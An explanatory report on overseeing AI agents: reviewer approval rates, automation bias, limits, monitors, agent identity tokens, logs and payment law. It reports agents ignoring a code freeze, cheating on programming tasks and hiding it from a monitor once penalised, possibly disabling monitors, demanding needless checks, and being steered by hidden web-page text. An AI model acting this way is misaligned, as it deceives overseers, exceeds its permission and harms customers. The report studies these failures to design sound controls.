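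In a 2025 randomised trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases to diagnose with help from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice, although all the doctors were free to ignore the advice. The trial was small and used written cases, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a hospital.

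These experiments tested advice, whereas an agent asks for permission to act. The best data on permission come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with long experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

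Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That may be sensible for a programmer, who can test the result and restore an earlier version. It suits a lender less well, because the lender's reviewer cannot run a test to find out whether a refusal was fair. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and mostly cover programming.

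An approval rate of 93% could mean that users click without reading or that most requests are harmless. In the lender's example, 92 of the 100 actions that reach the reviewer are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve 92%. A reviewer who approved 92 at random would have the same approval rate but would probably stop at most one of the eight harmful actions. To tell the two apart, the lender has to slip in some requests it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewer approves.

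The number of approval requests may make people careless. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online login standards, South (2025) warns that users will face thousands of authorisation requests and approve them by reflex. This is a forecast, but organisations create the same situation when they require approval for every step.

The design of a prompt can change what people do. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at Google, in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), redesigned the Chrome browser's warning about insecure connections so that turning back was the prominent choice and continuing took more effort. The share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, although the researchers admitted they had failed to write a warning people understood well. If a lender copied this design, its reviewer might refuse more often without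 making better decisions.

*To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Some of the 199 participants had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, or had to wait for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than participants who received the suggestion with an explanation. They also liked these designs least, so a company that judges its approval screen by user satisfaction may remove the features that reduce these errors.

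### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that restricted fully automated decisions, told staff to keep their discretion, or required meaningful human input. All of them depended on people spotting an algorithm's mistakes, and Green concluded from the research that people mostly cannot do this reliably.

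He then argued that such policies can do harm. A public agency that wants to use a faulty or contested system can present its human reviewer as the safeguard, which gives the system unearned legitimacy. When the system hurts someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer for approving the decision. In the lender's case, the person blamed would be an employee who had 30 seconds, did not choose the agent and could not change it.

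Green wanted agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a particular decision, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before submitting the proposal to public review. He did not propose removing people, but an agency that could not show that its reviewers catch errors would have to redesign the process or abandon the system.

One reply is that reviewers do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists other roles, including giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, and slowing a process down. An applicant may reasonably want to speak to someone even if that person rarely changes the outcome. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but Green's argument still applies where a law relies on them for safety, as Article 14 does in requiring human oversight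 to aim to "prevent or minimise" risks.

A defender of the AI Act could add that it takes account of Green's evidence, since it names automation bias and requires training. It also places its duties on providers and deployers, so an organisation cannot meet them by blaming an employee. But Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and they question whether a duty to make people aware of it is enough. The Pakistani trial supports their doubt, because its doctors had training and still followed bad advice.

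Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better where people already outperformed the AI. A reviewer is therefore most likely to help when she knows something the agent does not, for instance because she can phone the applicant.

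The AI Act largely fails to meet Green's demand for evidence. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch, and providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance. A regulator could get much of this evidence without new legislation by asking providers for the results of tests with planted errors.

### Limits, delays and other designs

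A lender can combine approval with other controls. The table compares six of them for the agent that takes 2,000 actions a day.

| Design | Reviewer's work | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | None per action | Forbidden or oversized steps | Wrong steps within the limits |
| Approval for costly or irreversible steps | About 16 actions a day | Serious errors visible in the file | Errors in steps labelled harmless |
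| Delay before a step takes effect | Depends on who checks | Errors that someone notices in time | Anything nobody looks at |
| Reversal | Complaints and corrections | Errors that someone reports | Consequences outside the lender's records |
| Sampling afterwards | 100 actions a day | Repeated errors | Most one-off errors |
| Automated monitor | The monitor's alerts | Errors like those it was tested on | Unfamiliar errors, and some familiar ones |

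Limits on what an agent can do work at any speed. An agent with no means of deleting records cannot delete them when no reviewer is watching, and a cap of 50 refusals a day would halt an agent that began refusing everyone. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to chosen files and network connections cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. People who govern AI in companies also favour automatic controls. In a survey of 370 executives by Elsayed and Jones, 80.2% rated safeguards that block agents for breaking policy as critical or highly critical. The survey's 40% figure for human oversight of high-impact decisions counts only "highly critical" answers, so it does not show that executives value human oversight less.

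A limit on each action may not limit the total effect. An agent allowed to refund fees of up to £500 can make 40 refunds of £450 in a morning and give away £18,000. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on agents' permissions and identified limiting combined effects as one of the main unresolved problems. The problem is worse when several agents each stay within their own limits.

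Approval is more practical if the lender requires it only for steps that cannot be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, the lender's reviewer would have 16 actions a day and could check them all in 80 minutes, at five minutes each. But the estimate relied on a language model to classify the actions, and a lender's agent may well take more irreversible steps than a programmer's. Someone must also correctly label which steps are irreversible. An address change is easy to undo, for example, but it can send the next letter, with its deadline, to the wrong house.

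Under a European Commission proposal described in William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), consumers would choose whether a shopping agent must ask them to confirm every contract, only certain contracts (such as those above a maximum price), or none. If the agent's provider were paid for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the consumer had chosen. The proposal excludes financial services and is not yet law.

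A delay gives someone time to object before a step takes effect, but it does not help the reviewer read faster. If the lender held every action for 30 minutes, about 125 would be waiting at any moment, and at 30 seconds each the reviewer could read only 60 in that time. A delay is more useful when it brings in someone with new information. The lender could tell an applicant a day ahead that it plans to refuse her and show her the facts it relied on, and she might notice that the agent had misread her salary. For a fraud agent, a delay would often defeat the purpose, because the thief could empty the account in the meantime.

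A lender can easily reverse a mistake if it keeps the earlier version of every record. But it can only do so after someone reports the mistake, and withdrawing a refusal does not compensate an applicant who has already taken a more expensive loan elsewhere.

Sampling is better at finding faults that recur. If the reviewer examines 100 randomly chosen actions each day after the event, each harmful action has a 5% chance of being among them. With 10 harmful actions a day, she has a 40% chance of seeing at least one on a given day and a 92% chance over five days, assuming she recognises it. She would miss a single harmful action that never recurs 95% of the time.

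Guda and colleagues, for example, deployed agents to check customers' identities for a consumer credit product, and the agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day. Internal audit found the most consequential failures, which simulated attacks had missed. An outdated policy had led the agents to demand extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. A reviewer approving one case at a time could easily have mistaken each extra check for caution, but an auditor comparing the cases with the current policy could see the pattern. They were describing their own system, and they do not say how many customers were affected.

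### Who checks the monitor?

An automated monitor, often a second AI model, can check every action before it takes effect. Anthropic built one for Claude Code and reported that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. If it performed equally well for the lender, it would stop about 8 of the 10 harmful actions, twice as many as the filter and reviewer together, and would wrongly block about 8 harmless ones. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Going beyond a programmer's instructions is also a different error from misjudging a loan, so the error rates may be different for the lender.

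Monitors can fail in ways that a person reading their alerts would not see. If the monitor and the agent use the same model, both may misread the same bank statement. Text in an applicant's uploaded document could manipulate the monitor as well as the agent. An agent with enough access might also disable the monitor, as OpenAI's internal agents reportedly could.

Training an agent can also make its monitor less reliable. In a 2025 experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to watch another that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the agent's written reasoning and 60% when it saw only the agent's actions. When the researchers penalised the agent during training for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the agent kept cheating, but its written reasoning no longer revealed it. A lender that saw alerts fall after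 such training might wrongly conclude that its agent had improved.

Reading a random sample of the actions a monitor passed is a slow way to measure how often it misses harmful ones. In the lender's example, the monitor passes 1,900 actions a day, 2 of them harmful, and a reviewer who read 100 would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the harmful ones. Planting harmful actions in a test copy of the system is much quicker. If the lender planted 50 and the monitor missed 10, the lender would have a rough estimate of the miss rate, 20%, by the end of the day. That estimate would cover only the kinds of harm the testers thought to plant, so the lender would still need the random sample to find other kinds.

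## How can anyone tell which agent acted, for whom and within what limits?

An auditor who finds a harmful action in a sample needs to know which agent took it and who authorised the agent. The records often do not show this, because the agent used a person's login.

### Why a login cannot separate a person from her agent

Suppose Ana gives an AI agent her username and password for a rail ticket website. When the agent logs in, the seller's software finds that the password matches its record, as it would if Ana, her husband or a thief had typed it. The seller could try to guess who logged in from typing speed or internet address, but software can imitate a person, and a fast typist can look like software.

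A shared account has the same weakness. If five employees and two agents buy tickets through one company login, the seller's log lists one buyer, who could be any of the seven. An agent that borrows a person's login can also do everything that person can. Ana's agent could see her past journeys, change her address or cancel her season ticket. Her instruction to spend at most €150 would exist only in the agent's prompt, much like the code freeze that Replit's agent ignored.

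NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, says that people commonly give agents their own credentials. It warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that they cannot credibly deny it. If Ana shared her login with an agent and later denied buying a ticket, the seller could not tell whether she was lying, mistaken or right.

Many programs connect with an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Giving the agent its own key would distinguish it from Ana, but this helps only partly. NIST points out that anyone who obtains the key can use it, that such keys usually grant broad access, and that people often leave them in unprotected files and logs.

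Agents that operate a web browser are the hardest to distinguish from people, because they click the same buttons. South describes a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, under which the company running an agent attaches a cryptographic signature to each request for a web page. With the signature, the ticket website could identify which company's agent was visiting, but it would not have proof that Ana had sent it.

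### Ana's ticket, step by step

Now suppose Ana does not share her password. At 14:00 she asks a travel assistant, an AI agent, to buy one train ticket to Frankfurt from one seller, for at most €150, before 18:00. The assistant sends her to the seller's login page, where she signs in. The page shows the permissions the assistant is requesting, and she approves them. The seller's login service then issues a token, a small file that the assistant will present when it buys the ticket.

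| Entry in the token | Ana's example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Permission number | 4471 | Lets Ana withdraw the permission and the seller count purchases |
| Issuer | The seller's login service | Shows whose signature to check |
| Person | Ana's customer number | Shows whose authority the agent is using |
| Agent | Travel assistant, session 82 | Shows who is acting |
| Recipient | This seller | Makes the token invalid elsewhere |
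| Action and limit | Buy one ticket for at most €150 | Sets what the agent may do |
| Validity | 14:00 to 18:00 | Ends the permission automatically |
| Agent's public key | A long number | Makes a stolen copy useless by itself |

The login service signs the token with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the assistant changed €150 to €1,500 in the token, the signature would no longer match. The assistant signs each request with its own private key, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

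When an agent asks to buy a ticket, the seller's software runs six checks:

1. The signature on the token is genuine.
2. The token names this seller as the recipient.
3. The time is between 14:00 and 18:00.
4. The agent has signed the request with the key that matches the token.
5. The request is for one ticket costing no more than €150.
6. Ana has not withdrawn permission 4471, and nobody has used it already.

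The software can perform the first five checks with the token, the request and a clock. The sixth needs a record that the seller keeps, because a token does not change when someone uses it. The seller must also complete the sale and mark the permission as used in a single step. Otherwise two requests that arrive together could both pass the check, and Ana would pay for two tickets.

A limit on total spending is harder to enforce across several sellers. If Ana had allowed three sellers and a combined €150, each seller would know only about its own sales. The agent could spend €150 at each, €450 in all, unless the sellers shared a running total.

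At 15:00 the travel assistant finds a suitable train and hands the purchase to a booking agent run by another company. The booking agent can't use Ana's token because it does not hold the matching key. The travel assistant therefore requests a new token from the login service in the booking agent's name, for at most €120 and valid until 16:00. The service issues the token because every limit is at least as tight as Ana's. It would refuse a limit of €200 or an expiry of 19:00. If the booking agent involved a third agent, that agent could get a token for at most €120, expiring by 16:00.

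Even if each permission in such a chain is narrower than the one before, the total they allow can grow. Suppose the assistant obtained a one-ticket token for each of three booking agents. Each token would be within Ana's limit, but together the agents could buy three tickets. To prevent this, every token must carry the number 4471, and the seller must count purchases against that number.

South compares two ways of narrowing a permission. In the ticket example, the assistant goes back to the issuer for a narrower token, which takes a little time but lets the issuer control and withdraw every token. With formats such as macaroons, the assistant can add a restriction by itself. A macaroon ends in a code calculated from its contents. To add "at most €120", the assistant calculates a new code from the restriction and the old code, then replaces the old code with the new one before passing the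 macaroon on. The booking agent could add more restrictions in the same way but could not remove one, because it cannot calculate the old code from the new one. But the issuer may not know that the narrower copy exists.

At 15:12 the booking agent buys a ticket for €112. The seller's log records the time, the price, the booking agent's session, the assistant that passed on the permission, Ana's customer number, permission 4471 and the limits in force. If the agent had used Ana's password, the log would show only that Ana bought a ticket at 15:12. The seller should also log refusals, because ten attempts to buy a €400 ticket would be an early sign that the agent was faulty.

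If nobody had bought a ticket, the booking agent's token would have expired at 16:00 and Ana's at 18:00, without anyone having to act. Ana could also have withdrawn permission 4471 in her account at 14:30. The seller checks its own list of permissions, so the withdrawal would have applied to the next request.

Withdrawing permission takes longer to work if a separate organisation, such as Ana's bank, issues the token and the seller checks only the signature. The bank could issue tokens that last five minutes and stop renewing them when Ana changes her mind. A four-hour permission would then need 48 tokens, and the agent could use it for at most five minutes after she withdrew it. South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, which caps the damage if the seller learns of a withdrawal late. None of these measures would reverse a completed sale.

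### Acting as Ana and acting on Ana's behalf

The table compares the two arrangements.

| | Acting as Ana | Acting on Ana's behalf |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent presents | Ana's password, or a session she has already opened | A token that names both Ana and the agent |
| What it can do | Everything Ana can do on the site | Buy one ticket within her limits |
| What enforces the limits | Only the agent's compliance with her instructions | The seller's software |
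| What the log shows | Ana bought a ticket | The booking agent bought a ticket for Ana under permission 4471 |
| How Ana stops it | She changes her password and may have to sign in again everywhere | She withdraws one permission |

The better record can also count against Ana. If she complained about the €112 purchase, the seller could show that she had approved purchases of up to €150. With a shared password, neither side could prove much.

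Letting an agent act as Ana is practical because it already works on almost any website without the seller's cooperation. NIST accepts that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. It adds that businesses have little or no control over the identity of their customers' agents. A rail website cannot choose which agent Ana uses, whereas a company can require its staff to use an approved one.

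### What OAuth provides and what it lacks

Most of Ana's token could be built with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to her account on another service without sharing her password. Version 2.0 dates from 2012. Anyone who has clicked "Allow" to let a calendar app read her email account has probably used it. OpenID Connect, which is built on OAuth, also lets the program check who has logged in.

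An ordinary OAuth permission is fairly broad, such as "read calendar" or "make purchases". The Rich Authorization Requests extension can specify an amount and a seller, and the Token Exchange extension can name both Ana and the agent acting for her. Ana's token therefore requires no new cryptography, but the seller and the companies behind both agents must support the same optional extensions and interpret them in the same way.

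South judges that OAuth works well when one organisation controls everything and the user is present. An employee's assistant can query the company's customer database and update its project software, because one login service covers both. Problems arise when an agent needs access to another organisation's systems, keeps working for hours after the user has left, or serves several people at once. If an agent answers questions in a team's chat channel, and Ana may see salaries but her colleague may not, no widely used protocol specifies whose rights apply, so the agent has to decide.

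OAuth also identifies a client, which is a program that thousands of people may use. A seller that saw only the travel assistant's client number could not tell Ana's session from anyone else's. Token Exchange can list the earlier agents in a chain, but under its rules the recipient must base its decision only on the person and the current agent. The ticket seller could record that the travel assistant was involved, but would not use that fact when deciding whether to allow the purchase.

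Agents often reach other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI models to tools and data. MCP originally had no authentication, and its developers added OAuth later. According to South, MCP then relied on a feature that lets any program register itself automatically. This is convenient, but a service can end up with many registered clients, none of them linked to a real company.

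The number of such connections is growing quickly. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. They conclude that few documented deployments reliably let someone trace an agent's action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what the person delegated, and contest it afterwards. Their review covers published work, so it may miss companies that do this well but have not published an account of it.

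OAuth is designed for someone who is there to click "Allow", which is a problem if the cheapest ticket rises to €160 while Ana is in a meeting. With an OpenID standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, the assistant can send a request with the seller and the new price to Ana's phone and carry on with other work until she replies. This protects her only if the requests are rare enough that she reads them.

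### Proposals for identifying agents

Researchers proposed identifiers for agents before most standards bodies took up the subject. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggested giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as each aircraft has a serial number as well as a model name. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. In Ana's case, a seller that saw session 82 behaving strangely could block it without blocking every customer's travel assistant.

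Identifiers are only useful if agents carry them, and someone planning a fraud has no reason to attach one. Chan and colleagues therefore looked at how other parties could encourage adoption. A seller might offer identified agents faster service or higher spending limits. Such incentives would work without a law requiring identifiers, but they would not reveal who was behind an agent that had none.

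*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) focuses on linking an agent to the person it acts for, and proposes three connected tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token refers to both and sets out what the agent may do. The paper also proposes translating ordinary-language instructions into rules that software can enforce. If Ana said "nothing too expensive", the system would have to turn this into an amount, and she would need to see that amount before it took effect. The paper presents a design and reports no trial with users.

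The OpenID Foundation paper of October 2025, which South edited, covers more ground. It describes four ways to give an agent an identity:

- A company can treat the agent like any other piece of its software, with added details such as the model and its version.
- A login service can derive the agent's identity from the user's own, which suits Ana.
- Organisations can agree to recognise the identities that others issue.
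- An agent can hold its own keys and prove its identity directly to anyone.

The paper predicts that companies will adopt the first approach soonest. It also warns that vendors such as Microsoft and Okta are building separate systems that are only partly compatible. An agent might then need a different identity for each service, and investigators would have to match those identities.

Other industry groups have reached similar conclusions. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) proposes that companies extend the identity systems they already use for staff, giving every agent a distinct identity with its own lifecycle and accountability. In a March response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) identified a gap between the detailed controls that people and agents expect from identity systems and those that organisations have put in place. Members of both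 groups sell or run identity systems, so they have an interest in this diagnosis, but NIST's account of shared passwords and exposed keys supports it.

NIST began its own project in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how to bind its actions to a person's approval, and how to give it only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what that will be. They listed existing standards that might help, including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running software a cryptographic identity.

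The concept paper focused on agents that organisations use internally, and Booth and colleagues left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. The project's initial scope therefore included a company's calendar assistant but not the rail seller's problem with Ana's agent. Starting with internal agents was reasonable, since a company controls both the agent and the systems it uses, but strangers' agents are harder to deal with.

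The project has since moved towards consumers. The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. On 27 October Booth and three co-authors (2026) published ten principles for business and consumer use in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The principles would make every agent traceable to whoever launched it and keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable. They would also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to attempt.

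NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully satisfy every principle, Biometric Update reports. No one has yet shown that a complete system can meet all ten. NIST plans laboratory demonstrations and then a practice guide with worked examples. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the responses and is taking comments continuously, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

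On 9 July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, announced a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI. The ITU says the group will look for gaps in existing standards and prepare for new ones. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that 54 governments backed the group, and that the ITU's security standards committee increased its work items on AI agents from eight to 25 in a year.

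The ITU does not enforce its standards (The Next Web, 2026), so their influence depends on governments and companies adopting them. A common format would still help a Spanish seller recognise a token from a Korean agent company, but agent companies may settle on their own formats before the ITU finishes.

### What a valid permission cannot do

Germany has two cities called Frankfurt. Ana has a meeting in Frankfurt am Main, in the west, but suppose the €112 ticket was to Frankfurt an der Oder, on the Polish border. The seller would still have verified both agents, the price and the time. Its log would be complete and accurate, and could help establish which agent made the mistake, but the identity checks would not have detected it.

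Ana could have included the destination in her permission, and the seller would have refused the sale. But she would need to anticipate every mistake, such as the wrong date or a nonrefundable fare. Writing a permission that covered them all would take her about as long as buying the ticket herself.

Other people can also exploit a valid permission. Suppose the travel assistant buys a €149 fare because hidden text on a web page instructed agents to choose it. The purchase is within Ana's limit, but she would never have chosen it. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Surapani and colleagues argue that a check should consider the source of the content that prompted an action, as well as who holds the authority. The seller cannot check the source because it receives only the request. Software on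 the assistant's side would have to track which content came from Ana and which came from a web page.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose checking each action before it takes effect. Their system, AgentBound, compares the action with the agent's delegated permission, with rules the owner has written and signed, and with the website's description of what the action does. Each comparison results in permit, review or deny, and AgentBound applies the strictest result. If Ana's rules required her approval for non-refundable tickets above €100, and the seller labelled the €112 ticket non-refundable, AgentBound would stop the purchase and ask her. If AgentBound denied a purchase, her approval could not make it valid, because a reviewer cannot extend the original permission.

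AgentBound could catch the wrong Frankfurt only if someone had written a rule that covered it. Kaul and colleagues also leave attacks through hidden instructions outside its scope. They have designed a benchmark to measure how often it decides correctly and how many violations get through, but they report no results yet, so AgentBound's value in practice is unknown.

Ana's permission can also become outdated before the agent uses it. If someone cancels her meeting at 15:00, the agent still has valid authority to buy the ticket at 15:12. Checking the token again would not help, because it has not changed. Ana would have to withdraw the permission, or the system would need access to her calendar and a rule linking the ticket to the meeting.

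Kaul and colleagues address part of this problem for agents that run repeatedly, such as one that buys Ana's commuter ticket every Monday. Ana would sign a long-term permission that does not itself authorize purchases. Each Monday the system would use it to create a short-lived permission under her latest rules. If she changed her limit on Sunday, the new limit would apply on Monday. If she changed it after the system had created Monday's permission, the new limit would apply the following week, unless she withdrew that permission.

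*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a system that reduces or restores an agent's authority as the conditions that justified it change. In its main example, developers have tested a trading agent in calm markets. The system gives the agent's current authority a version number, say 41, and the agent places an order, which waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, markets become volatile, so the system cuts the trading limit and changes the version to 42. The software at the end of the queue rejects the order because it carries version 41, and the agent has to request authorisation again.

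Mehdi Shajari, the paper's author, tested this design in software, including its rejection of outdated orders. The tests used a single trading set-up and a simulated broker, and Shajari does not claim that the results apply to other fields or prove that the system prevents harm. He also notes that strict protection depends on where the last check takes place. If the seller checks Ana's permission and charges her card two seconds later, and she withdraws permission in between, it could be too late to stop the charge.

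### Who should hold the logs?

In the ticket example, the companies running the agents have Ana's instructions and a record of the steps the agents took. The seller has the token and a record of the sale, but does not know that Ana wanted Frankfurt am Main. Ana knows what she meant and may have a copy of what she typed. Anyone investigating why Ana got the wrong ticket would need at least two of these records.

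The agent's operator usually has the most detailed log and a stake in what it shows, as OpenAI did after the Medicare incident. A second record kept by someone else, as in Knight Capital's case, makes the operator's account easier to check. The seller and the operators should therefore keep separate logs, linked by the permission number, and send Ana a copy of the entry for each purchase. An operator that altered its log would then have to explain why the log didn't match the seller's.

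Technical measures such as hash chains can make changes to a log easier to detect. Software calculates a short code from each log entry and the code of the entry before it, so changing entry 40 would also change its code and every code after it. Anyone who had saved the original code of entry 60 could then see that the log had been altered. A hash chain does not reveal an action that nobody recorded, and an operator that alone held all the codes could rewrite the entire chain. It helps most when someone outside the company regularly receives the latest code.

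The agent itself should not be able to write to or delete the log, as NIST's ten principles require. In AgentBound, a related approach by Kaul and colleagues, the agent signs a record of each decision, and a separate service signs both the record and the agent's signature. An outsider can then check which rules applied and whether they led to the recorded decision. But AgentBound assumes that nobody has stolen the signing keys and that the records are stored where they cannot be secretly changed. If one company ran the agent, the service and the storage, an outsider would still have to trust that company.

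Laws do not yet provide a general answer. The EU AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but only for high-risk systems, and a ticket-buying agent would not normally count as one. An operator that keeps logs for only a few weeks may have deleted Ana's instructions before she discovers the mistake at the station.

An independent organisation could hold the logs for everyone, which would reduce operators' influence over the evidence but put very sensitive records in one place. If Ana's agents took 40 actions a day, the organisation would receive 14,600 entries about her in a year, including her journeys, purchases, medical appointments and messages. A thief, a curious employee or a government could learn far more from those records than from any one seller's log.

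*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) examines identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways of learning who uses agents and for what. It finds that each can be more or less intrusive, and warns about privacy and the concentration of power. A log of amounts and times reveals much less than a log of prompts, which might show that Ana needed the ticket because her mother was in hospital. The seller doesn't need to know that, and an investigator would need to only if there were a dispute about what Ana had asked for.

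Identifiers can expose people even without the prompts. If Ana's agent presented the same number to the railway, a pharmacy and a clinic, the three could combine their records. South describes cryptographic methods that would let an agent prove a single fact, such as having permission to spend €150, without revealing anything else about itself. No one has yet combined these methods satisfactorily with existing identity standards and legal requirements, and the seller would still need some way to trace a disputed purchase.

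A simpler method is to give each seller a different number for the same customer, which OpenID Connect already allows. The sellers could not easily match their records, and the issuer could still identify Ana if a court ordered it to. But the issuer would know every seller she used. If Ana's bank issued her tokens, it could avoid learning the sellers' names only by leaving the recipient out of each token, and her agent could then use the same token at any shop that accepted it.

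## How do payment and account rules deal with an agent acting for a customer?

A signed permission can prove what a customer allowed an agent to do, but lawmakers wrote the payment rules for customers who act for themselves. They assumed that a person would apply for the account, approve each online payment, and know afterwards whether she had agreed to it.

### Rules that expect a person

European anti-money-laundering law extends the identity checks at account opening to anyone acting for the customer. If Ana's brother applies for her under a power of attorney, the bank must confirm his authority to act for her and verify both their identities. An AI agent has no passport or face, so it cannot take his place. It can fill in the form, but Ana has to do the selfie check herself. From July 2027, Article 76(5) will also require meaningful intervention by a person at the bank.

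Consent is also harder to establish when an agent ticks the boxes on the form. In Biometric Update's *AI agents may shift where consumers abandon bank onboarding*, Moritz Kremer of Signicat, which sells digital identity services, warns that a provider that lets agents apply can no longer assume that acceptance of its terms reflects the customer's intent. The concern is fair, although many customers who accept terms themselves have not read them.

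Two-factor approval is hard to adapt to agents. In the EU and the UK, a bank must normally obtain two kinds of proof before it sends an online payment, such as the customer's phone and her fingerprint. The approval must be for a specific amount and payee, so that a criminal cannot reuse it for another payment. If the customer gives her approval before the agent has found anything to buy, there is no payee or exact price to approve. If she waits until the agent has found something, she has to be available then, which removes much of the point of using an agent. She could give the agent her password and the codes sent to her phone, but she would probably breach her duty to protect them.

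The exceptions to customer approval help agents only a little. EU rules let payment firms skip approval for some low-risk payments of up to €500, depending on the firms' fraud rates. A subscription needs approval only when the customer signs up, but this assumes an agreement with a known seller, so it suits a monthly train pass better than shoes from whichever shop the agent picks. The United States has no general federal approval requirement for card payments, so agents face fewer obstacles at checkout there.

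Refund rules depend on whether the customer authorised the payment. If a thief uses Ana's card details, a European or British bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. If she approved the payment herself, she generally has no such right, even if the seller cheated her. A purchase by an agent is hard to classify this way, because Ana agreed to spend the money but did not choose the seller.

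Most payment laws require a bank to trace each payment to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised representative, according to Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note published by the International Monetary Fund. When an agent pays, the customer may have given only a general permission that covers the payment, with no instruction for that transaction. Davidovic and Tourpe add that when an agent makes something up and sends money to the wrong place, it is hard under existing rules to separate unauthorised use from the customer's own negligence.

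### One wrong pair of shoes

Suppose Ana asks her agent to buy size 39 trail running shoes for up to €200 without checking with her first. The agent pays €180 to a seller that advertises what she wants. The seller sends cheap road shoes with a copied logo, then stops answering messages.

Ana authorised an agent to buy trail shoes for up to €200, and it chose the seller and the price. Her bank approved a €180 payment without knowing it was for shoes. If her agreement with the bank allows an agent to pay for her, the payment is probably authorised in the EU, the UK and the United States, so she has to rely on rules about sellers who cheat. These rules differ by country and payment method. The table assumes the same purchase in local currency.

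| How Ana paid | Her best claim | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| EU, card | A chargeback under the card scheme's rules | The seller, or the bank that handles its card payments |
| EU, bank transfer | A claim against the seller | Ana, if the seller has disappeared |
| UK, credit card | A claim against the card issuer for the seller's breach of contract | The issuer, unless it recovers the money |
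| UK, bank transfer | Reimbursement for a scam payment, if the rules cover a deceived agent | The sending and receiving banks, and Ana for up to £100 |
| US, credit card | A billing dispute over goods not delivered as agreed | The seller, its bank or the card issuer |
| US, debit card | A chargeback under the card scheme's rules | The seller or its bank, or Ana if the claim fails |

In a chargeback, the customer's bank takes a card payment back from the seller's bank. Contracts between banks and the card schemes provide for chargebacks, so Ana depends on her bank to pursue one. British credit card customers have a stronger right under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, which makes the card issuer liable along with the seller for an item costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. Ana could lose this protection if the agent's provider took her payment and then bought the shoes itself, because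 the law normally requires a direct link between the card issuer and the seller who broke the contract.

The British reimbursement rules for bank transfers apply to customers whom a fraudster has deceived into paying. In Ana's case, the seller deceived the agent, and she never saw the listing. Her bank could argue that nobody deceived its customer, and Ana could reply that the agent acted for her. Even if she won, the bank could deduct an excess of up to £100. If the shoes cost £155, she might get back only £55.

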